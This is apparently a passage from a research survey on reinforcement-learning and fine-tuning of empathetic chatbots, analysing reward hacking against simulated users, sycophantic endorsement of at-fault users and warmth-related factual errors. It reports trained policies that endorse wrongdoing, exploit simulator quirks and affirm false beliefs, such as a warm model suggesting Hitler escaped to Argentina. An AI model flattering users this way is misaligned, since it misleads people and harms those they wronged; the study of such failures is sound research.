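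Training reduced the policy's general ability only slightly. For PPO with reasoning, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8 to 76.6, a difference of six problems. The score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6, while the coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0. These losses are much smaller than the drop of about six points that Huang and colleagues saw on instruction-following tests when they trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics, although the models and tests differed.

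### What the policy learned to do

DeepSeek-V3 also sorted the policy's replies by type of support. During training, praise and what the researchers call "deep empathy" became much more common. With PPO and reasoning, deep empathy increased about eightfold. Advice remained rare, but it went from worsening users' moods to improving them. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy.

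Some of the increase could be endorsement or invented experience, which the published totals don't separate from real understanding. The deep empathy category includes working out what the user really needs, but also agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself. In one example from the sorting instructions, the supporter recalls crying under a quilt in their last year of high school, which a chatbot cannot have done. The praise category includes approval of the user's actions.

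### Training with harder users

The researchers also built a harder simulator, whose users never revealed their intentions and responded well only when the policy addressed those intentions. The same sample replies improved these users' moods 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the standard users.

The policies trained with PPO on the harder users did worse, even when the test also used harder users:

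| Training users | Reasoning | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

A likely reason is that a weak policy rarely pleased the harder users. When nearly every attempt leaves the user unhappy, the rewards are all low and barely distinguish promising replies from poor ones. The policy that reasoned before replying did better, perhaps because its reasoning sometimes identified what the user wanted. Increasing the difficulty gradually might have avoided the problem, but the researchers didn't test this.

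The easier, standard users may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address their goal, according to the paper's appendix. This helps a policy start learning, but it also lets the policy earn some reward with comforting words that would suit almost anyone.

### Does the simulated mood resemble a real one?

One argument for using SAGE's emotion scores as a reward is that they agree with psychological measures. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, the scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how understood, respected and honestly treated a client feels in counselling. They correlated at 0.79 with a measure of empathy in individual replies.

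Instead of asking clients to fill in the questionnaire, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 read the simulated users' inner thoughts and rate how well they matched 12 statements from a short version. By default, DeepSeek-V3 had also written those thoughts and chosen the emotion scores. The correlation of 0.82 therefore shows that the simulator is consistent with itself, since good moods go with thoughts that sound like those of someone who feels understood, but it isn't evidence that real people would feel the same way.

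Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a human evaluation to the published version of the paper and found that the simulator's emotional reasoning was consistent with human judgments 85.3% of the time. This is better evidence because it comes from people, but they were judging whether simulated reactions were plausible, and a person in distress might react quite differently.

Even a perfectly accurate simulator could reward the chatbot for telling users what they want to hear. A real user who wanted to be told that an argument was their sister's fault might well feel better on hearing it, and an accurate simulator would predict that improvement.

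### Does the design prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues argue that RLVER is less open to reward hacking than a learned reward model, partly because developers can read the simulator's reasoning. This should make a shortcut easier to diagnose, but only if somebody reads the reasoning and recognises the shortcut. If the simulated user thinks the chatbot was kind to tell them they did nothing wrong, that reasoning will not look like an error.

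RLVER also argues that a single trick earns less reward when the simulated users vary. This is plausible, since constant praise would annoy a user who wanted critical analysis. But DeepSeek-V3 plays all of the users, and if it responds too warmly to certain phrases, it may do so whichever persona it has. Variety also doesn't stop a policy from learning a different trick for each kind of user, as Williams and colleagues' policies did when they could tell users apart.

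The paper also reports that the policies that reasoned first did not gain their early advantage by writing more. This makes it unlikely that RLVER simply rewarded length, as Echo-N1's first reward model did, but it does not rule out other shortcuts.

A stronger test would compare the training reward with an independent judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues used this comparison to find that much of the apparent progress under a weak judge was false. In RLVER, DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both training and testing, so any quirk the policy exploited in training would raise its test score too. Its results on new scenarios show that the policy didn't just memorise the old ones, but it could still have exploited the simulator.

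The researchers also had a language model grade the policies on five other qualities, including depth of empathy, insight and the usefulness of suggestions. Every policy trained with the standard simulator improved on all five. These grades are useful because they don't depend on the simulated user's mood. But the five qualities don't include honesty or fairness to other people, so a policy that endorsed the user's view could have earned the same grades.

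### An audit with hostile users

RLVER's tests assume that users are honest and cooperative. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the trained models with users who are not. Its Adversarial Empathy Benchmark has six kinds of difficult conversation, in which users may distort what happened, become increasingly upset or press the chatbot for unconditional validation. The scoring penalises formulaic replies.

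The audit covered 480 conversations with two RLVER models and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without reasoning. The RLVER model trained with PPO and reasoning scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. None of its conversations collapsed, and its rate of detecting users' hidden intentions was 47% higher.

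A second measure, the Emotional Consistency Score, assesses how well a model tracks a user's emotional state, separately from how well it improves that state. The trained and untrained models did not differ significantly on this score, even though the trained model was better at improving simulated users' moods. This result is somewhat at odds with the trained model's higher rate of detecting hidden intentions, which suggests that it wasn't merely soothing everyone in the same way.

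In the audit, hostile simulated users did not break the policy. S K and colleagues limit their conclusions to this family of simulators and say the results are not evidence of inner understanding or readiness for clinical use. The untrained model's fairly high score of 0.761 suggests that the test is much more lenient than RLVER's own, where the original model failed in 76% of conversations.

The users most relevant to the question of endorsement are those who demand unconditional validation. A high score with them would be reassuring if the policy had stayed kind without telling them they were right. The overall score doesn't show whether it did, because a policy could also satisfy such users by giving in.

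### Repetitive empathy

A reward for the final mood doesn't directly discourage repetition. If a sympathetic phrase gains 5 points every time, the reward gives the policy no incentive to try anything else. Wang and colleagues report that policies trained without reasoning tended to settle on generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone".

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured this kind of repetition in other chatbots. They labelled each sentence of a reply with any of ten tactics it used, such as validating feelings, asking a question, giving advice or paraphrasing. They then calculated how often a tactic used in one turn appeared again in the next, which they call stickiness:

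stickiness = P(tactic appears in this turn | it appeared in the previous turn)

In 322 emotional support conversations with real users, stickiness ranged from 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. The chatbots gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and asked questions in 25–34%, while the humans asked questions in 42%. Chatbots and people scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

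These chatbots are several years old, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. The human conversations also came from a different source, which could account for part of the gap. Still, the repetition seems to matter to users, who were somewhat less willing to talk again to chatbots that repeated the same tactics more often (a rank correlation of −0.29).

To counter the repetition, the researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using a method called MINT, or Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training. It uses GRPO with a reward for empathy and an added reward for novelty:

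novelty = min(Σ Q(k) log(Q(k) / P(k)), 5)

Here Q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply, and P(k) is its share in the supporter's previous turn. The sum is the KL divergence between the two, the same quantity used in the KL penalty, but this method rewards it. The researchers add 0.1 to every tactic's count because any tactic missing from the previous turn would otherwise make the sum infinite and raise the novelty to its cap of 5. They also tested a term that rewards using several tactics within one reply.

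Suppose the supporter's last turn was two sentences validating the user's anger at their sister. Two more validating sentences would have a novelty of 0, one validating sentence and one question would score about 0.64, and two questions would score about 2.03. Used alone, this reward would push the policy to abandon validation entirely after one turn, even if the user was still crying. The empathy reward is meant to prevent this.

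MINT raised empathy scores by an average of 25.3% over the original models and reduced stickiness by 26.3% in the larger model. It did better on both measures than training for empathy alone, which suggests that variety and quality need not conflict. If GPT-3.5-turbo's stickiness of 0.52 fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.38, still well above the human figure.

The evaluation covered single replies written to continue conversations between two people, so it tested whether the policy could vary its approach after a human supporter's turn, but not whether it would keep doing so over a long conversation of its own. A language model gave the empathy scores, and its ratings agreed moderately well with experts' (weighted kappa of 0.58). Zhan and colleagues did not apply MINT to RLVER, so nobody knows whether the two rewards would work well together.

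A chatbot that endorses the user's view could vary its tactics without becoming more honest. It could validate the user's anger in one turn, ask what else the sister has done wrong in the next, and then advise the user to wait for her apology. Each turn would earn a high novelty reward for using a new tactic, but all three would take the user's side.

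## What changes when more simulated users want validation

Zhang and colleagues, who also audited Kardia-R1, varied the share of RLVER's validation-seeking users in the training pool and kept the rest of the training the same. As that share grew, the policy became more likely to tell any user that they had done nothing wrong, including users who had asked it to be honest.

### The training runs and the test

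The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and RLVER's mood reward, and hid each user's goal from the model. They changed the mix of RLVER's 500 user profiles so that 0%, 12%, 24.6% (the original share) or 50% of users sought validation. They trained once with the 12% mix and three times with each of the others, for ten runs of 100 steps each.

The set-up differed from RLVER's in two ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rather than DeepSeek-V3, simulated the users, and the advantage formula used a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation, so that the same difference in reward had the same effect in every run.

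The test used 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had used posts from this forum to build a benchmark called ELEPHANT, treating the top comment's verdict as the community's. By that standard, half of the 1,000 writers were at fault.

Each model wrote one reply to the post alone, and others to the post followed by a request, either for reassurance or to be told directly if the writer was in the wrong. Two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, then sorted the replies into endorsement, challenge or neither, without being shown which model had written a reply or what request had followed the post. As in the Kardia-R1 audit, a reply that named any fault of the writer's didn't count as endorsement.

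Two student annotators, who didn't know the hypothesis, labelled 150 of the replies using the same method. They agreed on 132, and on those the judges matched their decisions about endorsement 97% and 96% of the time. Of 52 warm replies that also named a fault, the judges labelled only seven as endorsement. The measure therefore separates endorsement from warmth reasonably well.

### More endorsement, even for people who ask for honesty

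Before training, the model endorsed 34% of at-fault writers who made no request. After training without validation seekers, it endorsed 34–36%. Every run that included them ended above the original model's rate. On average, each 10-point increase in validation seekers' share of simulated users raised endorsement by 3.1 percentage points as measured with Qwen3.6, and by 4.4 with Gemma-4. At RLVER's own share, the rise would be roughly 8 to 11 points.

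The overall trend is clearer than the result of any single run. When writers asked for honesty, endorsement rose by 13.4 and 6.4 points in two of the runs where 24.6% of simulated users wanted validation, and by 10.6 and 20.9 points in two where 50% did. Roughly doubling the share of validation seekers therefore didn't guarantee a larger change.

Asking for honesty gave little, if any, protection. Across the six runs at 24.6% and 50%, endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11.1 points when they asked for honesty and by 12.7 points when they made no request. The rise was an estimated 13% smaller with the request, but the margin of error runs from −18% to 34%, so the request may have made no difference. Even before training, the request lowered the original model's endorsement by only 3.7 points according to one judge and 0.8 according to the other.

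The researchers repeated the 50% condition with Llama-3.1-8B and stopped training after 30 steps. Endorsement rose by 18 to 22 points when writers asked for honesty. It also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without any validation seekers, so the mix of users may not explain the whole increase in that model.

### A lower bar for endorsement

A policy could endorse more people who are at fault because it has become worse at telling them apart from people who aren't, or because it distinguishes them as well as before but sides with the user on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study, for example, how people decide whether they heard a faint sound.

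Imagine that the policy gives every writer an innocence score and endorses those whose score clears a bar. Writers who are not at fault score higher on average, but the groups overlap. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of not-at-fault writers that the policy endorses and F is the share of at-fault writers, then

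d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The original model endorsed 61% of writers who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, or z-values of 0.28 and −0.41. Its d′ was therefore about 0.69 and its c about 0.07, so its bar for endorsing a writer was slightly above the midpoint.

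Raising the share of validation seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46, according to Qwen3.6's labels. The table shows how that drop would change the original model's rates if discrimination stayed the same. The last row shows a model that endorses as many people overall, but regardless of who is at fault.

| Model | Endorsed when not at fault | Endorsed when at fault | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
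| Original model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Bar lowered by 0.46 | 77% | 52% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| No discrimination | 64% | 64% | 0 | −0.37 |

The measured results were close to the middle row. d′ rose slightly, by 0.12 with Qwen3.6's labels and 0.06 with Gemma-4's. Adding the 0.12 rise to the calculation gives 79% and 50%. The average rise of 3.1 points per 10 points of share would also give 50%. c fell more with Gemma-4's labels, by 0.69. The pattern was much the same when writers asked for honesty.

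Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this change. The model with the lower bar for endorsement makes fewer mistakes about people who are not at fault but more about people who are, and the two nearly cancel out. If we count it as correct to endorse people who are not at fault and to withhold endorsement from those who are, the original model is right 63.5% of the time and the model with the lower bar 62.5%.

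Users who did nothing wrong benefit from this, because they are more likely to be told so. It harms users who were at fault and the people they hurt, such as the sister. Training the policy to judge fault better might still be worthwhile, since a d′ of 0.69 is not very good, but it wouldn't undo the effect of this training. To undo that, the policy would have to require stronger evidence before telling users they did nothing wrong.

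The policy's threshold for endorsing writers also shifted gradually. With 50% validation seekers, the policy endorsed 40–42% of at-fault writers after 30 steps. With 24.6%, the rise in endorsements appeared by step 60 in one run and step 100 in another. Discrimination held steady throughout under Qwen3.6's labels. Gemma-4's labels were noisier, and under them discrimination dipped from 0.72 to 0.60 early in one run.

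### Testing other explanations

Training with more validation seekers also moved the policy further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. To check whether any sufficiently large change could have made the policy more agreeable, the researchers compared checkpoints at the same distance from the original. Endorsement rose with distance only when the training included validation seekers, and it rose faster when there were more of them. Without them, endorsement rose or fell by no more than 3 points at any distance.

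The researchers also tested whether the emotion score itself caused the rise in endorsement, by replacing it with Qwen3.6's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. Qwen3.6 had no access to the user's profile, goal or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation seekers from zero to 50% still increased endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion reward.

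This matters to developers who use rubrics because a judge can reward a chatbot for giving users what they want without being told what that is. The judge read the user's messages, in which validation seekers sound happier after hearing that they were right, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores. A judge that saw only the chatbot's replies might avoid this problem, but it would also lose evidence about whether the replies helped. The experiment didn't include such a judge.

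The wording of the requests made little difference. The researchers wrote four more versions of each, and in every run with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers, a rise still occurred with at least three of the four new honesty requests. An increase also appeared with a third, more lenient judge, GLM-4-9B, but it was only 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation seekers. Training was in Chinese and testing was in English, so the policy had learned something more general than a few stock phrases.

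### Why the policy lowers the bar for everyone

When the policy can't tell users apart, it learns from their average reaction. Suppose that, for the message about the sister, validation seekers would end the conversation 0.3 happier after an endorsing reply than after a candid one, and other users would end it 0.2 less happy. If s is the share of validation seekers, the average gain from endorsing is

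0.3s − 0.2(1 − s)

When 24.6% of simulated users want validation, this comes to −0.08, so candour gets more reward. At 50%, it comes to +0.05, so endorsement gets more reward even though half the users dislike it.

If the fault were much smaller, so that other users were only 0.05 less happy after an endorsing reply, endorsement would already earn more reward than candour with 24.6% of users seeking validation. If the fault were much worse, and the others were 0.5 less happy, candour would still earn more at 50%. As the share of validation seekers grows, endorsement earns more for increasingly serious faults, but always for the milder ones first, so the standard for endorsement falls while the model still distinguishes milder faults from more serious ones. These figures are invented, and real training wouldn't follow them exactly.

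Earlier theory predicted some kind of averaging. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when something hidden affects people's choices, a standard reward model ranks replies by their average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. Shapira and colleagues' result about gaps in average reward also suggests averaging. Neither result shows whether a policy would stop distinguishing between users who are at fault and those who aren't, or would just endorse both more often.

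The training conversations give some idea of how this happened. Guesses about a user's goal based on their opening message had a balanced accuracy of only 63%, compared with 50% for chance. During training, the policy's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, although these users hadn't come for endorsement.

GRPO can't easily correct this once the policy endorses users often enough. In each training step, the policy held four conversations with each user and learned only from the differences between them. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them endorse the user is about 25% (0.71⁴) at the first endorsement rate and about 72% (0.92⁴) at the second. When all four do, a user who would have preferred a challenge has none to reward.

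### When the policy knows what the user wants

In further runs with RLVER's mix, either the system prompt stated the user's goal or the user stated it in the first message. These were the runs that reproduced the targeting Williams and colleagues found. The policy gave validation seekers far more endorsement than it gave at-fault writers with other goals.

When the system prompt stated the user's goal, endorsement changed by 27 to 55 points more for validation seekers than for others, as measured by Qwen3.6. When users stated the goal themselves, the average difference was 21.5 points. At-fault writers who asked for honesty still received more endorsement than from the original model, but only by about 3.5 points.

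Stating the user's goal protects most people who want candour, but it doesn't improve the policy's judgement. Someone who screamed at their sister and wants to hear that it was fine would almost certainly hear that, and so would someone who had done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't propose stating the goal as a solution, partly because most real users never do so. A commercial chatbot might fall somewhere between the two patterns, since a user's wording or history often gives a partial clue to their goal.

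### Why standard tests missed the change

Three existing measures showed little or no sign of the change. One was ELEPHANT's own measure of emotional validation, applied to the same replies. The trained models scored between 8.4 points lower and 1.8 points higher on it than the original model.

ELEPHANT defines emotional validation as reassurance and empathy without critique, but its judge also counted most warm replies that named a fault as validating (73–92% for the Qwen-family models). "I can see why that hurt, and I think you owe her an apology" and "anyone would have snapped" would probably both count as validating, so the score wouldn't change if training replaced the first reply with the second.

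This weakness is limited to one of ELEPHANT's measures. Cheng and colleagues also measured moral endorsement, which is how often a model clears someone whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The average across eight models was 42%. The user-mix experiment measured something similar. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a more recent version of ELEPHANT that also includes pairs of posts telling the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that endorses both parties is probably siding with whoever is writing, so testing with these pairs might well have revealed the lower bar.

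ELEPHANT also includes a case where the bar moved the other way. Cheng and colleagues asked models for a bare verdict, with and without a sentence requesting direct advice "even if critical". With the sentence, the share of at-fault writers that Llama 4 Scout cleared fell from 34% to 8%, but the share of innocent writers it blamed rose from 38% to 77%. By the formulas above, d′ hardly changed, going from 0.72 to 0.67, while c rose from 0.05 to 1.07. The added sentence made the model harsher but no better at telling who was at fault. A developer who looked only at the at-fault posts would have mistaken this for a large improvement.

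SycophancyEval, the test set from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, mostly concerns facts and the user's stated opinions. In one test, the model answers a factual question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Another measures whether a user's guess sways the model's answer. On these two tests and an emotional variant, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original. The Llama model's score rose by 6 points on the test with guesses. By comparison, the same models' endorsement of at-fault writers had risen by 6 to 25 points.

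At least in these models, excusing someone's behaviour and giving in on a factual point are evidently different tendencies. Cheng and colleagues had found something similar when comparing companies' models. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of their eight models on personal advice, although an earlier study had ranked it the most sycophantic on factual questions.

EQ-Bench 3 looks more promising because it uses role-played situations such as family and workplace conflicts, and one of the eight qualities it lists for comparing models is "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene". The original model scored 50.3 out of 100, and the 15 trained models scored between 48 and 58. Scores did not consistently rise or fall with the number of validation seekers used in training. Repeating a run with a different seed could shift the score by about 4 points.

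A total like this can hide a change in one quality. If challenge counted for an eighth of the score, a fall of 16 points on it would lower the total by only 2, well within that noise. According to EQ-Bench, this kind of score is less sensitive than direct comparisons between models. Its website also shows ratings of how assertive or compliant models are, but those ratings don't affect the ranking.

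The simplest remedy is to report results separately for at-fault and innocent users, and to include some users who ask for honesty. Without both at-fault and innocent users, developers might mistake a harsher model for a more honest one.

### The same test on released models

The researchers also tested seven released models that other teams had trained for empathy, comparing each with its base model. They excluded one version of RLVER because about a fifth of its replies were cut off. According to both judges, five of the other six were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault writers who asked for honesty. Kardia-R1 had by far the largest published increase.

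Before running the test, they predicted in writing that MINT-4B, which Zhan and colleagues trained for empathy and variety, and RLVER trained with GRPO would show the effect. Of the two, only RLVER did, and its rate rose by 3.1 or 5.6 points depending on the judge. MINT-4B's rate fell by 0.4 points with Qwen3.6 as the judge and rose by 2.6 with Gemma-4. The smaller MINT-1.7B also showed the effect, even though both MINT models learned from an outside judge's empathy scores instead of a simulated user's mood.

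The mix of users is therefore probably not the only cause. As with Kardia-R1, these comparisons can't identify the cause in any one model, but they do show that a model can handle pressure well and still have this fault. One of the five models, RLVER trained with PPO and reasoning, is apparently the one that did so well with the hostile users in S K and colleagues' audit.

### Penalties that worked only sometimes

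As an obvious response, Zhang and colleagues reduced the reward when the policy endorsed users who wanted reflection or critical analysis, still without showing the policy which users these were. Endorsement fell in one of the three runs and rose in another. In the third, it fell in conversations like those in training but rose by 9.5 points when writers of Reddit posts asked for honesty.

Another experiment penalised endorsement only when the user was at fault. Training collapsed with the first version of this penalty. The second version eliminated endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and had no effect in the third. But it preserved more of the deserved reassurance than a penalty on all endorsement did.

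The results may be this erratic partly because a penalty shared by all four conversations with a user cancels out in GRPO. Whether the penalty has any effect would then depend on how often the policy happens to try something else early in training. The researchers tested neither this explanation nor the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

They suggest that developers audit the mix of simulated users, and perhaps add users who reward the chatbot for challenging them. Removing validation seekers prevented the increase in these experiments, but the resulting policy still endorsed about a third of at-fault writers, no better than the original model. It would also have had no training with people who badly want reassurance, some of whom deserve it.

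### How far the result might extend

The experiment depends on simulated users who reward endorsement when they want it. All the controlled runs used the same simulator, and Huang's comparison with real users showed that simulators differ in how they react to disagreement. Qwen3.6 also served as simulator and judge, though Gemma-4 and the human annotators provide some independent support. Real users might reward candour more or less often than the simulator did.

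Both policies were small models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A more capable model might work out what a user wants from subtler clues, which could lead it to target users who want validation instead of lowering the bar for everyone. It might also try honest but kind replies more often, giving training more of them to reinforce.

Reddit's verdicts are an imperfect standard for fault. Cheng and colleagues note that the forum's judgments may reflect the views of its particular users, and that some researchers find it too lenient and others too harsh. Its users also hear only one side of the story. These errors would affect the original and trained models alike, so they cast more doubt on the claim that a model wrongly endorses 34% of people than on the claim that training raised the figure.

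Finally, the models trained on whole conversations but wrote only one reply to each test post. Someone supporting a friend might reasonably start with comfort and raise the apology later, and a single reply can't show whether the policy would do the same. The policy could also keep endorsing the user's view, with each endorsement making the user more certain and the next one more likely.

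## Fine-tuning for warmth: effects on accuracy and agreement

Training a model to sound warm may make it less reliable, even without reinforcement learning. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach five models to imitate warm replies, so the models had no reward score to exploit. The warm versions made more factual mistakes than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

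The study appeared in *Nature*. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), has almost the same main figures and breaks the results down by model. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, partly replicated the work and argue that the training data, not the warmth, caused most of the decline in factuality and reliability.

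### Warmer replies with the same facts

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six categories, including factual questions, coding, advice and refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply as if the user's closest friend had written it, adding reassurance, validation and informal language. They instructed it to keep every fact and add little length, and compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had.

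They fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, and tested each after two passes through the data, when its warmth had mostly levelled off. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a text was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues later found that this measure matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of cases. Warmth and empathy are different, but the better evidence that the training worked is that human raters also found the new replies warmer.

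The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative (MedQA), and conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked their responses against the correct answers. Two of the researchers also marked a sample, and GPT-4o's marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and the other's 86%.

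### Errors before and after

Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The average relative increase was 60.3%, because the original models made few mistakes on some tests. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the 7.43-point average and closer to the results for the worst-affected models.

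Some of the mistakes were unrelated to pleasing the user. When asked for the deadliest war the United States did not fight in, the GPT-4o model fine-tuned for warmth named World War II, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

Other mistakes did involve agreement. The researchers added a false belief to each question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Each model answered the same questions with and without the belief, so errors it would have made anyway don't count as agreement. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answers that he died in Berlin, while the warm one answers that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

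Across all versions of the questions that included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

The researchers also added statements about the user's feelings that were unrelated to the question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." These widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.43 to 8.87 points, and sadness alone widened it to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

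In the preprint, the size of the effect varied by model. The table gives each model's error rates across the four tests, first for plain questions and then for questions with both a sad statement and a false belief.

| Model | Plain: original | Plain: warm | Sad and mistaken: original | Sad and mistaken: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.3% | 29.5% | 33.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% | 26.3% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
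| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | 32.1% | 25.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 17.7% |

Llama-8B's error rate rose by 15 percentage points for users who were sad and mistaken, but a developer who tested it only on plain questions would have seen no harm.

Averaged over the five models, the gap was 6.8 points for plain questions, 8.6 with a false belief, 11.3 with sadness and 14.7 with both. The last figure is only slightly higher than the roughly 13 points expected if the effects of the false belief and sadness were additive. The published paper reports 12.1 points for a false belief combined with any of the three emotions.

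Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may seldom combine a personal disclosure, signs of emotion and a factual question in one message. Their tests also left out most of what people ask a supportive chatbot. The researchers mention early evidence that warm models inappropriately affirm users more often when giving personal advice. This would fit the rise in endorsement of at-fault users in the user-mix experiment.

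### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, or on a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The four larger models apparently still had the knowledge but used it less reliably when answering in their own words. Weaker safety training is an unlikely cause of this decline, because the models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

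The warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), which could also have raised their error rate because the judge accepted an answer if any part of it was right. After adjusting for length, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

The most informative control was training for a cold style. According to the preprint, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the warm replies to be concise and neutral, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, and were always lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. The result also makes it unlikely that the warm rewriting had introduced false facts, since the cold replies would have kept many of them.

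However, the cold style was not neutral, because the instructions specified direct, information-focused replies. Llama-70B became more accurate than the original model, so training for directness may have hidden some harm caused by the conversations themselves. The comparison is also less controlled for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for its cold version.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any fine-tuning, also reduced accuracy in some cases, so changes to the model's weights can't be the only cause. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. In the preprint's results, Qwen-32B lost 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief, while Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions.

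### A replication with unaltered replies

Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ShareGPT replies that had not been rewritten in any style, a control the original study lacked. They used 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times as many as the original study, and three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the tests closest to those in the original study.

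| Test | Before fine-tuning | Unaltered replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Warm rewriting made almost no difference on average. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, because the training conversations were too unlike the test questions. The effect of warmth varied by model on TriviaQA, where Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower when trained on the warm replies than on the unaltered ones, while DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

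This objection is serious but doesn't overturn the original result. The replication used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave little room for a warm style to change the answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little change on a multiple-choice test. Small models may be more prone to general damage from fine-tuning, as Llama-8B's drop on MMLU suggests. The replication's test of agreement was also too hard to reveal much, because the models resisted the user's view only 4–6% of the time before training and could hardly get worse.

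The results from the cold control and the unaltered-reply control may both be correct for the amounts of data each group used. To measure how much of the 7.43 points came from warmth, researchers could train the original five models on the same 1,617 conversations with unaltered replies, then ask them the same open-ended questions.

The two groups also got different results for emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate statements before or after questions and found that the models became 5 to 24 points more honest under pressure. The improvement was larger when the statement came after the question; Ibrahim and colleagues had put it first. But accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of six cases. The untrained Llama model dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering their medical question.

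### Can better data teach both?

If mismatched conversations caused the loss, better-matched ones should prevent it. Shi and colleagues tested this with 4,803 prompts from the training portions of datasets similar to their tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies. The first was warm throughout, and the second matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

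On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the models trained on uniformly warm replies scored within 3 points of the original models. So warmth doesn't have to reduce factual accuracy, at least when the training questions closely resemble the test questions. Developers of companion chatbots can't expect such a close match, because users may ask about anything.

Results were less favorable on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally, and whether that neutral answer is true.

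| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
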